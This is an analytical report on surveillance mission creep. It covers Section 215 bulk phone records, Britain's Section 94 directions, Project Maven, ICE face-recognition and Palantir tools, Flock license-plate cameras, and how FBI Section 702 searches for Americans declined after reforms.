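The seriousness of the threat is the strongest part of the defense. Officials argued that bulk records might have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a September 11 hijacker who called an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. The board replied that the CIA already knew Mihdhar had a US visa and had failed to tell the FBI. Finding the San Diego number also would not have required the whole country's records.

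Secrecy also had a purpose, since terrorists who learn how an agency watches them can change their habits. That justifies hiding which companies supply data and how analysts search it, but not hiding what the statute allows. The board thought that when Congress was considering renewal, the government should have said publicly that it intended to use Section 215 for ongoing bulk collection.

### From the appeals ruling to expiry

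The ruling in *ACLU v. Clapper* did not stop the program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* pointed out that the judges sent the question of an injunction back to the lower court. They also relied on the wording of a statute, which Congress could change. Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, so Congress had to act within weeks.

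Congress let Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapse briefly, then passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015. The act required each order to use a "specific selection term", such as a telephone number, which ruled out a demand for everyone's records. According to the House committee's report, quoted by the blog emptywheel, the act was meant to "restore meaningful limits" on relevance, consistent with the appeals ruling.

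The act allowed 180 days for the change. The government asked to restart bulk collection in the meantime, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agreed, though it called the circumstances "quite extraordinary". The ACLU went back to the appeals court, which declined in October to intervene. Bulk collection under Section 215 ended in late November 2015, more than six months after the appeals court found it unlawful.

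In the successor program, telephone companies kept the records. The NSA could obtain the records of a phone number approved by the FISA Court, along with records up to two steps away from it. Even so, the agency received about 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. The 2017 total, which included duplicates, came from only 40 targets, an average of more than 13 million records per target.

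In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had acquired since 2015 under the new system, because companies had sent it some records it had no authority to receive. It suspended the program in early 2019. The oversight board later put the cost at about $100 million over four years. The program had yielded 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have.

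The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress in August 2019 to make the power permanent, in case it became useful again. Section 215 expired on March 15, 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal. The law then returned to its narrower wording from before 2001, except for investigations already under way. In September 2020 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, also found that the old bulk program had been illegal, but it upheld the convictions of Moalin and three other men.

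### Britain's telecommunications clause

British ministers found a similar power in the Telecommunications Act 1984, which was chiefly a law for privatizing British Telecom. Section 94 let a minister give telecommunications companies "directions of a general character" in the interests of national security, but it did not mention collecting data about calls. A minister could keep a direction from Parliament on grounds of national security, and companies could not reveal it.

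Ministers used these directions to obtain bulk communications data for GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, from 1998, and for MI5, the domestic security service, from 2005. The data covered who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content. Parliament passed a detailed law on access to communications data in 2000, but the agencies kept using Section 94 as well.

The home secretary, Theresa May, officially acknowledged the practice on November 4, 2015, as she introduced a bill to replace it. By then Snowden's leaks had prompted several official reviews, and the campaign group Privacy International had brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies.

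In October 2016 the tribunal held that the words of Section 94 were broad enough to authorize the collection under British law. But the European Convention on Human Rights requires interference with privacy to have a basis in law that people can know about. The tribunal found that the collection had breached the convention for seventeen years, largely because the public could not have known about it until the government publicly acknowledged it. From that date, with better supervision in place, the tribunal considered that the regime met the convention's requirement.

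The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly allowed the agencies to acquire such data in bulk, under warrants that a judge must also approve. In 2020 the European Union's highest court ruled that Section 94 had allowed more indiscriminate collection than EU law permitted, but Parliament had already replaced it. Under the definition of mission creep used here, the British collection stopped being creep when Parliament openly voted for it, although the agencies continued to receive much the same data.

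### Why one practice ended and the other became law

Section 215 allows an unusually clean comparison because its sunset clause forced votes both before and after the program was disclosed. Congress extended the section unchanged in 2010 and 2011, when the program was secret, but banned bulk collection in 2015, when the public knew about it. The deadline led to a real decision only once legislators could openly discuss what they were voting on.

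Disclosure also made the litigation possible, since the ACLU could hardly have challenged a program it did not know existed. The courts themselves had a modest effect in both countries. The American ruling put pressure on Congress but did not end the program by itself, and the British tribunal condemned past collection while allowing it to continue.

Usefulness probably explains much of the difference in outcome. NSA analysts searched from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, while MI5 made 20,042 applications to use its Section 94 data in 2015. The British agencies kept their data for one year, compared with five at the NSA. Frequent use does not prove value, but an agency that relies on a tool every day will fight harder to keep it, and British ministers told Parliament that the data had helped to stop attacks. The NSA gave up its successor program before Congress withdrew the authority. The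 original program's low value did not end it while it was secret, because hardly anyone outside the government could ask what it had achieved.

The public cannot tell whether similar legal interpretations now govern the use of AI. According to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), Congress has not addressed AI in Section 702 programs, and the FISA Court's March 2026 opinion on the program remains classified, along with any analysis of AI by the court. The NSA once decided that a record was not "archived" while it was still being loaded. A similar question is whether a model makes a "query" when it reads a database without anyone typing a name, and officials may already have answered it.

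## Systems extended to new targets, agencies and tasks

Officials can expand a tool's use beyond what was approved, without anyone reinterpreting the law behind it, by using it on different people, giving another agency access or adding a task. This has happened, to differing degrees, with three American systems: the Pentagon's Project Maven, the immigration agencies' databases and apps, and Flock Safety's license-plate cameras. Maven started with software that recognizes objects in video, and the other two mostly match faces or plates against stored records, so none of them began as a frontier model. All three grew into general-purpose platforms over several years.

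### Project Maven

Maven began as a way to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a memo by Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work, made processing this video for the campaign against the Islamic State group Maven's first task. At first the software looked for 38 classes of objects, according to a Department of Defense article from the same year. Most of the later dates below come from DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

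| Date | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Software labels objects in drone video | Deputy Secretary Work |
| 2022–2023 | The agency for satellite imagery and maps and the Pentagon's AI office take over most of the program | Defense Department |
| May 2024 | Palantir, a data-analysis company, wins a five-year, $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, at first for five military commands | Defense Department |
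| May 2025 | The contract ceiling rises to nearly $1.3 billion | Defense Department |
| February 2026 | The system helps select targets in the war on Iran | President Donald Trump ordered the war |
| March 2026 | The system is to become a permanent program with its own budget line by the end of September | Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg |

The early growth was planned. In his memo, Work told the team to bring similar technology to other intelligence missions once the video software succeeded, and Air University's *Project Maven industry day pursues artificial intelligence for DoD challenges* announced a second phase with a wider scope. Congress could also see the program in the budget. The Department of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*, its fiscal 2020 request, asked for $221 million and again described the work in terms of drone video.

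The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reported that by 2026 Maven was helping to identify targets for strikes, a different purpose from labeling drone footage. The offices that took over the program after 2022 disclosed little about it, so it is hard to tell from public documents who first approved that use, or when. Feinberg signed the memo making the system permanent nine days after the war began, and the public learned of it because journalists obtained a copy. Maven is a weak example of mission creep as defined here because senior officials with the authority to expand it did so, though with little public disclosure.

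*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check each target, and that leaders have confused speed with victory.

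On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) identifies the basic problem as an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November, so how much Maven contributed to the error is unknown. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

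Little has slowed Project Maven. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* describes how Google employees learned of the company's role within a year, and how people in the technology industry objected to the link with drone strikes. The program continued despite these objections. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that it had grown so well because it had "very little structure", and feared that formal status might stifle it. Her view is an argument for flexibility, but she also thought the system was moving into areas that Congress would want to oversee more closely.

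### Face recognition moves from the border to the street

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, are both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CBP runs a database called the Automated Targeting System, which DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) describes as a decision-support tool. A 2012 public notice described the database's purpose as assessing the risk posed by international travelers and cargo, but it also allowed DHS to use the data to help enforce any law the department administers.

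In 2025 ICE began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that stores its records in this database. An officer photographs someone's face or fingerprints, CBP's systems search for a match, and the app returns details such as a name, date of birth and possible citizenship status. The face-matching system ordinarily photographs people entering or leaving the country, according to *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, a report by the technology news site 404 Media based on leaked emails. In one of those emails, quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, deportation officers were told to use the app on people whose identity they did not know.

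In February 2025 the privacy officers of both agencies reviewed the app and found that it needed a full privacy assessment and a public notice, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. ICE published neither and relied instead on a 2019 assessment of another database, which covered people ICE already knew about. The officers acknowledged that the app might scan US citizens, that nobody could decline a scan, and that CBP would keep every photograph for fifteen years, even without a match.

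ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025, and the public learned of it from the press five weeks later. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 lists the app as "deployed" and "high-impact", but lists its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeal process as still in progress.

One safeguard weakened when the app moved from CBP, which built it, to ICE. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) objects that ICE treats a match as definitive, whereas CBP checks doubtful matches against identity documents. The letter cites a report that ICE wrongly concluded from a scan that a US citizen could be deported.

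### Citizens and protesters

Official statements confirm that immigration officers collect data on people they have not arrested. In April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, answered questions from 12 Democratic members of Congress in a letter first reported in *ICE denies having a protester database* (Joffe-Block, 2026). Lyons denied that ICE keeps a database of citizens who protest, but wrote that when officers collect information on people they do not arrest, ICE keeps it as "an official government record". In June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that the department had used face recognition on people gathered outside a detention center in New Jersey.

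Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) also reports, citing federal records, that officers have used the department's face images while detaining both suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters.

DHS's legal position is that officers collect such data when they suspect a crime, such as obstructing or assaulting an officer, or to protect their own safety. Police have long investigated people who attack officers, and dozens of people were arrested in connection with the New Jersey protests. Scarlet Kim, an ACLU lawyer, told Joffe-Block that senior DHS officials have described filming officers as potentially criminal, which would greatly expand the grounds for collecting data. Kim also pointed out that Lyons had denied only that a separate database exists, so the records could be in existing ones.

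The evidence that DHS punishes observers is weaker. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in July on behalf of itself and three women, alleges a secret policy of recording and retaliating against people who watch immigration officers. Nicole Cleland followed officers' cars in Minnesota on January 10, 2026. An agent addressed Cleland by name and mentioned face recognition, and three days later DHS revoked Cleland's membership in Global Entry, its fast-track program for low-risk travelers. Jacquelyn Ivey lost the same status ten days after an encounter in North Carolina. CBP's ombudsman restored it in March, 13 days after a news story about the case. The timing suggests retaliation, but DHS gave no reason in Cleland's notice, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

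Two Maine residents, Xenia Pantos and Carly Williams, give a more specific account. Protect Democracy's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that officers recorded the license plate of Williams's car on January 20 while Pantos was watching them. Two months later the couple drove back from Canada in Pantos's car, and they told Joffe-Block that a border officer looking at a computer screen asked about Williams's car. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that records in the Maine case show how ICE's data on its subjects can reach border screening. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the officer's question stemmed from the January recording.

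EPIC also alleges that in February 2025 DHS withdrew a 2023 directive that had barred the department from using face recognition to target people solely for exercising constitutional rights. EPIC infers the withdrawal from archived copies of the DHS website, which show that the document disappeared between February 14 and 19. Government lawyers in Maine told the court that a 2019 policy still prohibits officers from profiling people for protected speech. One of the lawyers conceded that officers who had threatened to put two observers in a database had not acted properly.

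The judge in that case, John Woodcock, declined to issue an emergency order against the data collection because the evidence was insufficient. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* reports that the observers had, however, provided evidence that officers twice violated formal DHS policy. The government said it had searched its records and found neither woman in a database, although the officers' photographs of them still existed.

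### Palantir's immigration software

ICE has also bought software that combines records about the people it wants to find. Its older case-management system, made by Palantir, holds information on schooling, family, employment and phone use, according to the ACLU. An ICE funding document for that system also mentions US citizens, because they can face criminal prosecution. The newer ImmigrationOS, for which ICE is paying Palantir $30 million, is meant to provide "granular tracking" of immigrants, including live monitoring of those who leave on their own.

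A related Palantir tool, ELITE, helps ICE find neighborhoods to raid, according to an ICE official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE*. Its address data includes health and benefits information. IBTimes UK reports that the agency running Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes, signed an agreement in 2025 giving ICE access to the records of about 80 million patients. Those patients gave their addresses to get medical care, so the agreement opens their data to both a new purpose and a new agency. The two agencies made this decision explicitly, but without the patients' involvement.

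ICE officials say the software is useful because it saves time. At a conference in Phoenix, a senior official said Palantir's systems had in effect put a list of 20 million people on officers' phones, according to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*. That lets officers find houses and people faster, but it doesn't show how often the addresses are right.

In *Mission Creep*, an article for the American Immigration Council, a nonprofit advocacy group, Hubbard (2026) argues that such systems can easily be turned on whole populations. Hubbard infers this from what the software can do. The article documents the use of face recognition and other surveillance tools on citizens, but cites no case in which ICE used ImmigrationOS to follow protesters.

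### Flock's license-plate cameras

Flock's cameras photograph the backs of passing cars and record their license plates. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the company has contracts with more than 5,000 law-enforcement agencies, and that police like the cameras because they help solve crimes. A city typically buys them to find stolen cars and local suspects. But Flock also lets police departments search one another's cameras, across a state or the whole country. An officer in another state can search a city's cameras by entering a plate and a reason, without needing the city's approval.

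Flock is the best-documented of these cases because its software logs each search. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* described logs that the site had obtained from police in Danville, Illinois, through a public-records request. They contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. ICE had no contract with Flock, but officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE". Some of these searches may have concerned serious crimes, as The Independent notes, but the stated reasons were too vague to tell.

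Counts from other cities vary widely. In Denver, police searched the data for ICE more than 1,400 times in the year from June 2024, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*. In Dallas, officers made 17 searches in 2025 to support ICE removals. Dallas police told The Barbed Wire, a Texas news site, that they do not enforce immigration law, but did not explain the searches. More than 50 agencies have also used the network to track protests, according to an Electronic Frontier Foundation analysis of 12 million searches, cited in a digest by the campaign site Fuck Flock.

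The largest imbalance was in Pflugerville, Texas, where a resident requested the camera search logs for February 16 to August 15, 2026. Hoodline's *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (2026) reports that city police had searched the cameras 5,078 times, while 459 outside agencies had searched them 1,597,918 times. Most of the outside searches were probably routine, since a single nationwide search covers every participating city's cameras. But officials had told residents that nationwide sharing was off.

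Flock responds that cities decide how to use the cameras and that its audit trail preserves every search. The company has also introduced software that flags unusual searches for review, and it calls any abuse "unacceptable" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. But local control has not always worked as described. In August 2025, after denying that it had any federal contracts, Flock admitted that it had run a pilot program giving DHS direct access, and it blamed "internal miscommunication".

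The audit trail is also hard to review. The activist site Have I Been Flocked estimates in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* that a town reviewing the national searches of its cameras would have to check about 150,000 a week. It also found hundreds of thousands of searches with no reason beyond "inv", "sus" or "test". Van Pelt (2025) reports in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that in December 2025 the company removed officers' names and license plates from the logs it gives to police departments. Without those details, a reviewer can hardly tell whether a search was part of a murder inquiry or a favor to ICE.

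In response to the disclosures, Pflugerville's city manager ordered staff to cover the lenses before the council had voted to end the contract. TechSpot cites a count by Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, of 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026) found only about 23 city councils that had voted since January to cancel, reject or switch off the cameras. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but even the higher one is small compared with more than 5,000 agencies.

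The cities that cancelled had several motives, including the cost of the cameras. Cancelling may not end this kind of surveillance. After Austin dropped Flock, it began considering a contract with one of Flock's competitors.

### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

Flock fits the pattern of mission creep best. Thousands of departments search a shared pool of data, each additional search takes an officer a few seconds, and the cities that own the cameras approve neither the new user nor the new purpose. Mobile Fortify also has shared data and quick searches. Whether its new use was approved is more debatable, because privacy officers reviewed the app and the 2012 notice allows the database to be used for any law that DHS enforces. DHS can therefore argue that street scans were always an authorized use. But as Kornweitz pointed out, a purpose stated this broadly excludes almost nothing.

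Maven is the clearest exception to the low-cost explanation. Nobody debated its new purpose in public, even though its expansion required large contracts and signed memos. The Medicaid agreement is an exception to the idea that data moves between agencies unnoticed, since officials on both sides had to sign it.

Sharing data also spreads its errors to everyone who relies on it, which is a separate problem from mission creep. An outdated record can mislead the people choosing targets, and a citizen wrongly matched by face recognition on a street can be misidentified again at an airport.

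The cases also differ in who could undo the expansion. In Pflugerville, one resident exposed it with a records request, and the council that had approved the cameras could cancel them. People whom ICE has scanned have no comparable remedy. Ivey regained Global Entry but has received no confirmation that DHS deleted the record behind the revocation.

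## FBI searches for Americans in foreign-intelligence data

The FBI's use of data collected under Section 702 is the best-measured test of internal approval and audit. For several years, FBI staff improperly searched foreigners' communications for information about Americans, including protesters and political donors. The bureau then changed its software, required approvals and began to discipline staff. By the official count, searches for information about Americans fell from nearly three million in a year to fewer than 8,000. The reforms clearly worked to a large extent, but several took effect at about the same time, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish. The count also omits searches run through one FBI tool.

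### From a foreign target to an American's name

The ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, explains how Section 702 works. An American's message can reach an FBI search in five steps:

1. **Certification.** Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the FISA Court to approve the categories of intelligence they want. The categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since April 2025, drug trafficking. The court also reviews the rules for targeting, minimization and queries.
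2. **Targeting.** Analysts pick a foreigner abroad who is likely to have such intelligence, and record their reasons. No judge approves the individual choice. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025.
3. **Collection.** American communications companies must hand over the target's messages, including those to and from Americans. This is the incidental collection described earlier.
4. **Storage.** Four agencies keep unedited messages. The FBI receives only those of targets relevant to its own full national-security investigations, about 3% of the total in 2025, or roughly 10,600 targets.
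5. **Query.** An FBI employee searches the stored messages. A search for an American's name, phone number or e-mail address is a "US-person query".

An FBI employee's query must be intended to find foreign intelligence. The employee must also have specific facts suggesting that the query will find some, and must design it to avoid returning unrelated material. Until April 2024, the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

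ODNI describes a query as a basic analytic step that collects no new data. Even an empty result can help, for instance by showing that a traveler merely shares a name with a terrorist. Critics call this a "backdoor search". Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* points out that the government would have needed a court order to target an American directly.

### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

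The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) traces the misuse to about 2016. The Justice Department lawyers who audit the FBI's searches found no significant problems in the program's early years, but then noticed a growing number of improper searches, many by staff who misunderstood the standard. Some employees were vetting people for damaging information without a specific reason to expect foreign intelligence about each person. A feature called a batch job let employees search for many names at once under a single justification, so one bad decision could cause thousands of violations.

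In October 2018 the FISA Court found that the FBI's procedures, as staff applied them, were inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In 2019 the FBI began requiring staff to justify a US-person query before reading its results. But staff could choose the justification from a menu, and serious violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 auditors found improper searches for people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020, suspects in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress.

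The court also doubted the FBI's report that it had run no US-person queries solely for evidence of a crime over a three-month period. It wrote in 2021 that this "strains credulity", the phrase Judge Walton had used in 2009 about the NSA's explanation. Since 2018 the FBI had needed a court order to read the results of some of those searches, but as of September 2023 it had never applied for one.

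Much of this was mission creep. Congress had approved the collection for foreign intelligence, and FBI offices came to use it for checks on Americans without anyone openly deciding that they should. But many of the violations were accidents caused by the software's design. The search system included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, so staff often searched it without knowing. Witnesses told the inspector general that the FBI chose this default to avoid missing information that might prevent an attack.

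### The official count

FBI staff ran up to 3.4 million US-person queries in 2021, according to the bureau's original method, which counted every search. Starting with the figures for 2022, the bureau counts each search term once, however many employees use it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General gives figures using the newer method back to 2020, and ODNI provides the latest figure.

| December to November | US-person query terms | Changes during the year |
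|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 852,894 | None of the main reforms; staff choose a justification from a menu |
| 2020–21 | 2,964,643 | Searches leave out Section 702 data by default; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; staff write justifications in their own words |
| 2021–22 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve sensitive searches; annual training begins |
| 2022–23 | 57,094 | Discipline for careless searches; lawyers approve all batches; staff write the justification before searching |
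| 2023–24 | 5,518 | A new law requires approval of every US-person query |
| 2024–25 | 7,413 | The FBI disables an uncounted search tool, then rebuilds it |

Just Security gives a 2022 figure of about 200,000, which includes duplicates, and calculates a 97.5% decline from that figure. Under the newer counting method, the decline from 2022 to 2024 was about 95%, so the change in method explains little of the fall.

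The figures count search terms rather than Americans. One person can account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several e-mail addresses. Companies are also US persons under the law. If one term in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. Some errors overstate the number of people and others understate it, and nobody has published an estimate of how many people the searches concerned.

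The 2021 peak is a poor baseline for measuring the reforms. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which the board's staff issued without a board vote, attributes nearly all the queries in the first half of that year to one user, who ran several huge batches to find potential American victims of a Russian cyber threat to infrastructure. The count still fell by more than 99% from 2020, a fairer baseline, to 2024.

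Part of the increase in 2025 has a fairly innocent explanation. Batch searches rose from 673 to 3,486, which is more than the total rose, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches. The FBI runs most of its searches for evidence in batches, and prosecutors must give defendants evidence that could help them. Searches to meet such legal duties rose from 113 to 1,081.

### Which reform reduced the searches

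Of the FBI's reforms, the change of default has the strongest evidence of reducing searches for Americans. In June and August 2021 the FBI altered its two main systems so that they searched Section 702 data only if the user asked for it. US-person queries dropped from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second. The FISA Court, comparing two three-month periods, called the new default the "only apparent explanation" for the decline it saw.

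That was too simple, because the first half of 2021 included the Russian cyber searches, and lawyers also began approving large batches that June. But the new default, which stopped staff from searching the data unintentionally, still looks important when the unusual batches are left out. In 2020 the FBI averaged about 426,000 query terms per half-year. The figure for late 2021 is almost 50% lower, even though it includes duplicates and the 2020 figure doesn't.

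Requiring approval for batch jobs probably explains much of the next decline. The FBI ran 153 approved batch jobs between March and November 2022, 62 in the following 12 months and 13 in the 12 months after that. Its effect on the quality of queries is clearer. Auditors had found tens of thousands of improper queries from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. From September 2023, when every batch job began to require a lawyer's approval, to the end of the inspector general's review, they found two that failed the query standard.

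Written justifications seem to have improved the quality of searches more than they reduced their number. The share of audited queries that failed the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and then to less than 1% in the year from April 2024. Employees who must write down the facts supporting a search have to check that such facts exist, and auditors can then test what they wrote. The 2019 menu had achieved neither. Even with the free-text version, until September 2023 staff wrote the justification after running the search, and some found ways to read the results without writing one. New training began in the same period, so the improvement can't be attributed to the justifications alone.

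The evidence that discipline helps is weaker. Under procedures from June 2023, an employee who searches carelessly can lose access to the data, and one who does so repeatedly can be reassigned. By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It suspended the access of all six employees and referred one other person for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. Even a rare penalty can frighten people, and staff now call the suspension "FISA jail". The inspector general thought the procedures had probably helped but could not measure by how much.

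Congress acted last, with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024, which turned several of the FBI's existing rules into law. The act also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each US-person query, except in emergencies, and the FBI chose to use only lawyers. It banned searches solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions for threats to life and for duties in court cases. The count fell by another 90% in the year the act took effect, but the act may not explain the whole drop, because that year began in December 2023, before the act passed and only six months after the disciplinary rules were introduced.

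Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has formally analyzed the decline, and the inspector general did not try to measure each reform's effect separately. About 94% of the fall from the 2020 level came before the 2024 act. The executive branch adopted the earlier changes without a new statute, but most of the pressure to do so came from outside the FBI. Justice Department lawyers found the violations, the FISA Court criticized them year after year, and the department's leaders ordered several of the changes, including the new default.

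The 2024 act also widened Section 702 by adding drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and expanding the definition of companies that must hand over data. Since Congress voted for both changes in public, neither is mission creep as defined here. The FISA Court refused the first version of the drug-trafficking rules in February 2025 because they did not protect Americans' information strictly enough, and approved an amended version in April. The limit on which companies are covered is weaker because it rests on a promise. The Justice Department told Congress by letter that it would apply the new definition only to one type of technology company, and it told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it has done so.

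### What the audits found after the act

The act also required the Justice Department to audit every search that the FBI labels as a US-person query. The FBI ran about 9,089 of these, including repeats, in the year starting April 20, 2024. The auditors also checked some searches that the FBI had labeled as concerning foreigners.

| Searches reviewed | Number | Broke a rule | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
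| All labeled US-person queries | 9,089 | 127 | 98.6% |
| Other queries, random sample from across the FBI | 498 | 4 | 99.2% |
| Other queries, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 149 | 98.6% |

The FBI once searched for 19,000 campaign donors in batches, but its violations are now mostly clerical mistakes. Of the 127 improper US-person queries, 68 failed the query standard itself: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the employee searched more broadly than the lawyer had approved, and only 18 because they lacked a sufficient factual basis. Most of the remaining violations were searches without prior approval, nearly half of them in the first two months of the new rule.

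Mislabeled searches are more worrying. Among searches that the FBI had labeled as concerning foreigners, auditors found 66, or 0.6%, that concerned Americans. The FBI had run most of these without the lawyer's approval, and the full audit would also have missed them. The annual statistics do not include the FBI's searches for foreigners, so the public cannot work out how many of those searches were actually for Americans.

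The compliance rates also depend heavily on the FBI's own records. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General accepted the auditors' legal judgments and did not check individual searches. The auditors cannot access the FBI's search systems themselves and work from logs the FBI sends them. The inspector general declined to conclude that the problem was over, because there was only one year of data and the FBI had a long history of violations.

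The FBI's own audit office did less than its mandate suggests. Attorney General William Barr authorized it in 2020, but during the inspector general's review its national-security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. In 2025 the FBI moved to fold the office into another division and eliminate the senior post at its head. The inspector general found the staff diligent, and they had built useful tools for tracking searches. The inspector general still advised the Justice Department's lawyers to keep reviewing every US-person query themselves.

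### Searches that staff no longer run

FBI and Justice Department officials worry that the controls now deter proper searches through paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment. Many queries find nothing, so an employee may decide that a search isn't worth the trouble. The evidence for this is thin. None of the employees who run queries told the inspector general that they were personally reluctant, although they had heard of colleagues who were.

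The concern still deserves weight, because when a search isn't run, it is hard to tell afterward whether it would have found a connection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff learned of several threats to life and infrastructure that the government averted partly through US-person queries, though the public version of their report gives few details. The Justice Department also told them that some FBI employees may be reading messages by hand to avoid running a query. This is slow and could expose more of an innocent person's correspondence than a narrow search would.

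The FBI reports that from 2023 to 2025 it opened no ordinary criminal investigation of a US person on the basis of Section 702 data. This measure is narrow because it excludes anyone the bureau considers a threat to national security, but it suggests that the data is not now a routine source of leads for ordinary policing.

### Politicians, journalists and religious groups

Since 2022 FBI staff have needed special approval for "sensitive" queries. Under the current rules, the deputy director must approve searches for politicians, political organizations and the news media, and an FBI lawyer must approve searches for religious groups and their leaders. Sensitive queries rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Over the same period all US-person queries rose by only a third.

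The FBI told the board's staff that it had not formally studied the increase, but suggested that it was caused by "significant operational need" and staff's better understanding of the rules. The second explanation is plausible, because employees who know the categories will label more searches correctly. There is also no sign of a return to the abuses of 2020. In the year to April 2025, staff labeled 1,075 searches as sensitive, including repeats and some matters outside the legal categories. Auditors found none that failed the query standard, though nine sensitive searches lacked the required approval. But that review ended before most of the 2025 searches took place.

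Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had refused several requests, some because they would have looked bad and others because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Nobody can check this, because the FBI records the requests that the deputy director approves but not those he turns down. The inspector general recommended a log of both. The FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough. The log would be worth having, because without a record of refusals it is hard to tell whether a deputy director reviews requests carefully or approves them automatically.

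The 2024 act bars political appointees from approving sensitive queries. The FBI's personnel office says the director is the bureau's only political appointee. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the bureau appointed him to a career position, so the ban did not apply to him. Bongino declined to be interviewed for the review.

### The filter that left no record

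In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers discovered that FBI staff had another way to search for Americans. While looking at a foreign target's messages, an employee could open a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target, select a name and see that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a query, so its system kept no record of it and required no justification or approval, even if the person was American.

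The lawyers notified the FISA Court, studied the tool for several months and concluded that using it counted as a query. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025 at their direction. It then rebuilt the tool to record each use and apply the normal rules, and turned it back on later that year.

Just Security argues that the true number of searches for Americans in 2024 and 2025 and the compliance rate are therefore unknown. The figures for earlier years may also be incomplete, since it is unclear when staff began using the filter. The government replies that most of the filtered searches would probably have been lawful. The filter only narrowed the results of an earlier query, which itself had to meet the standard. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff likewise considered the privacy risk minimal, because an employee using the filter mostly saw messages that the first query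 had already found.

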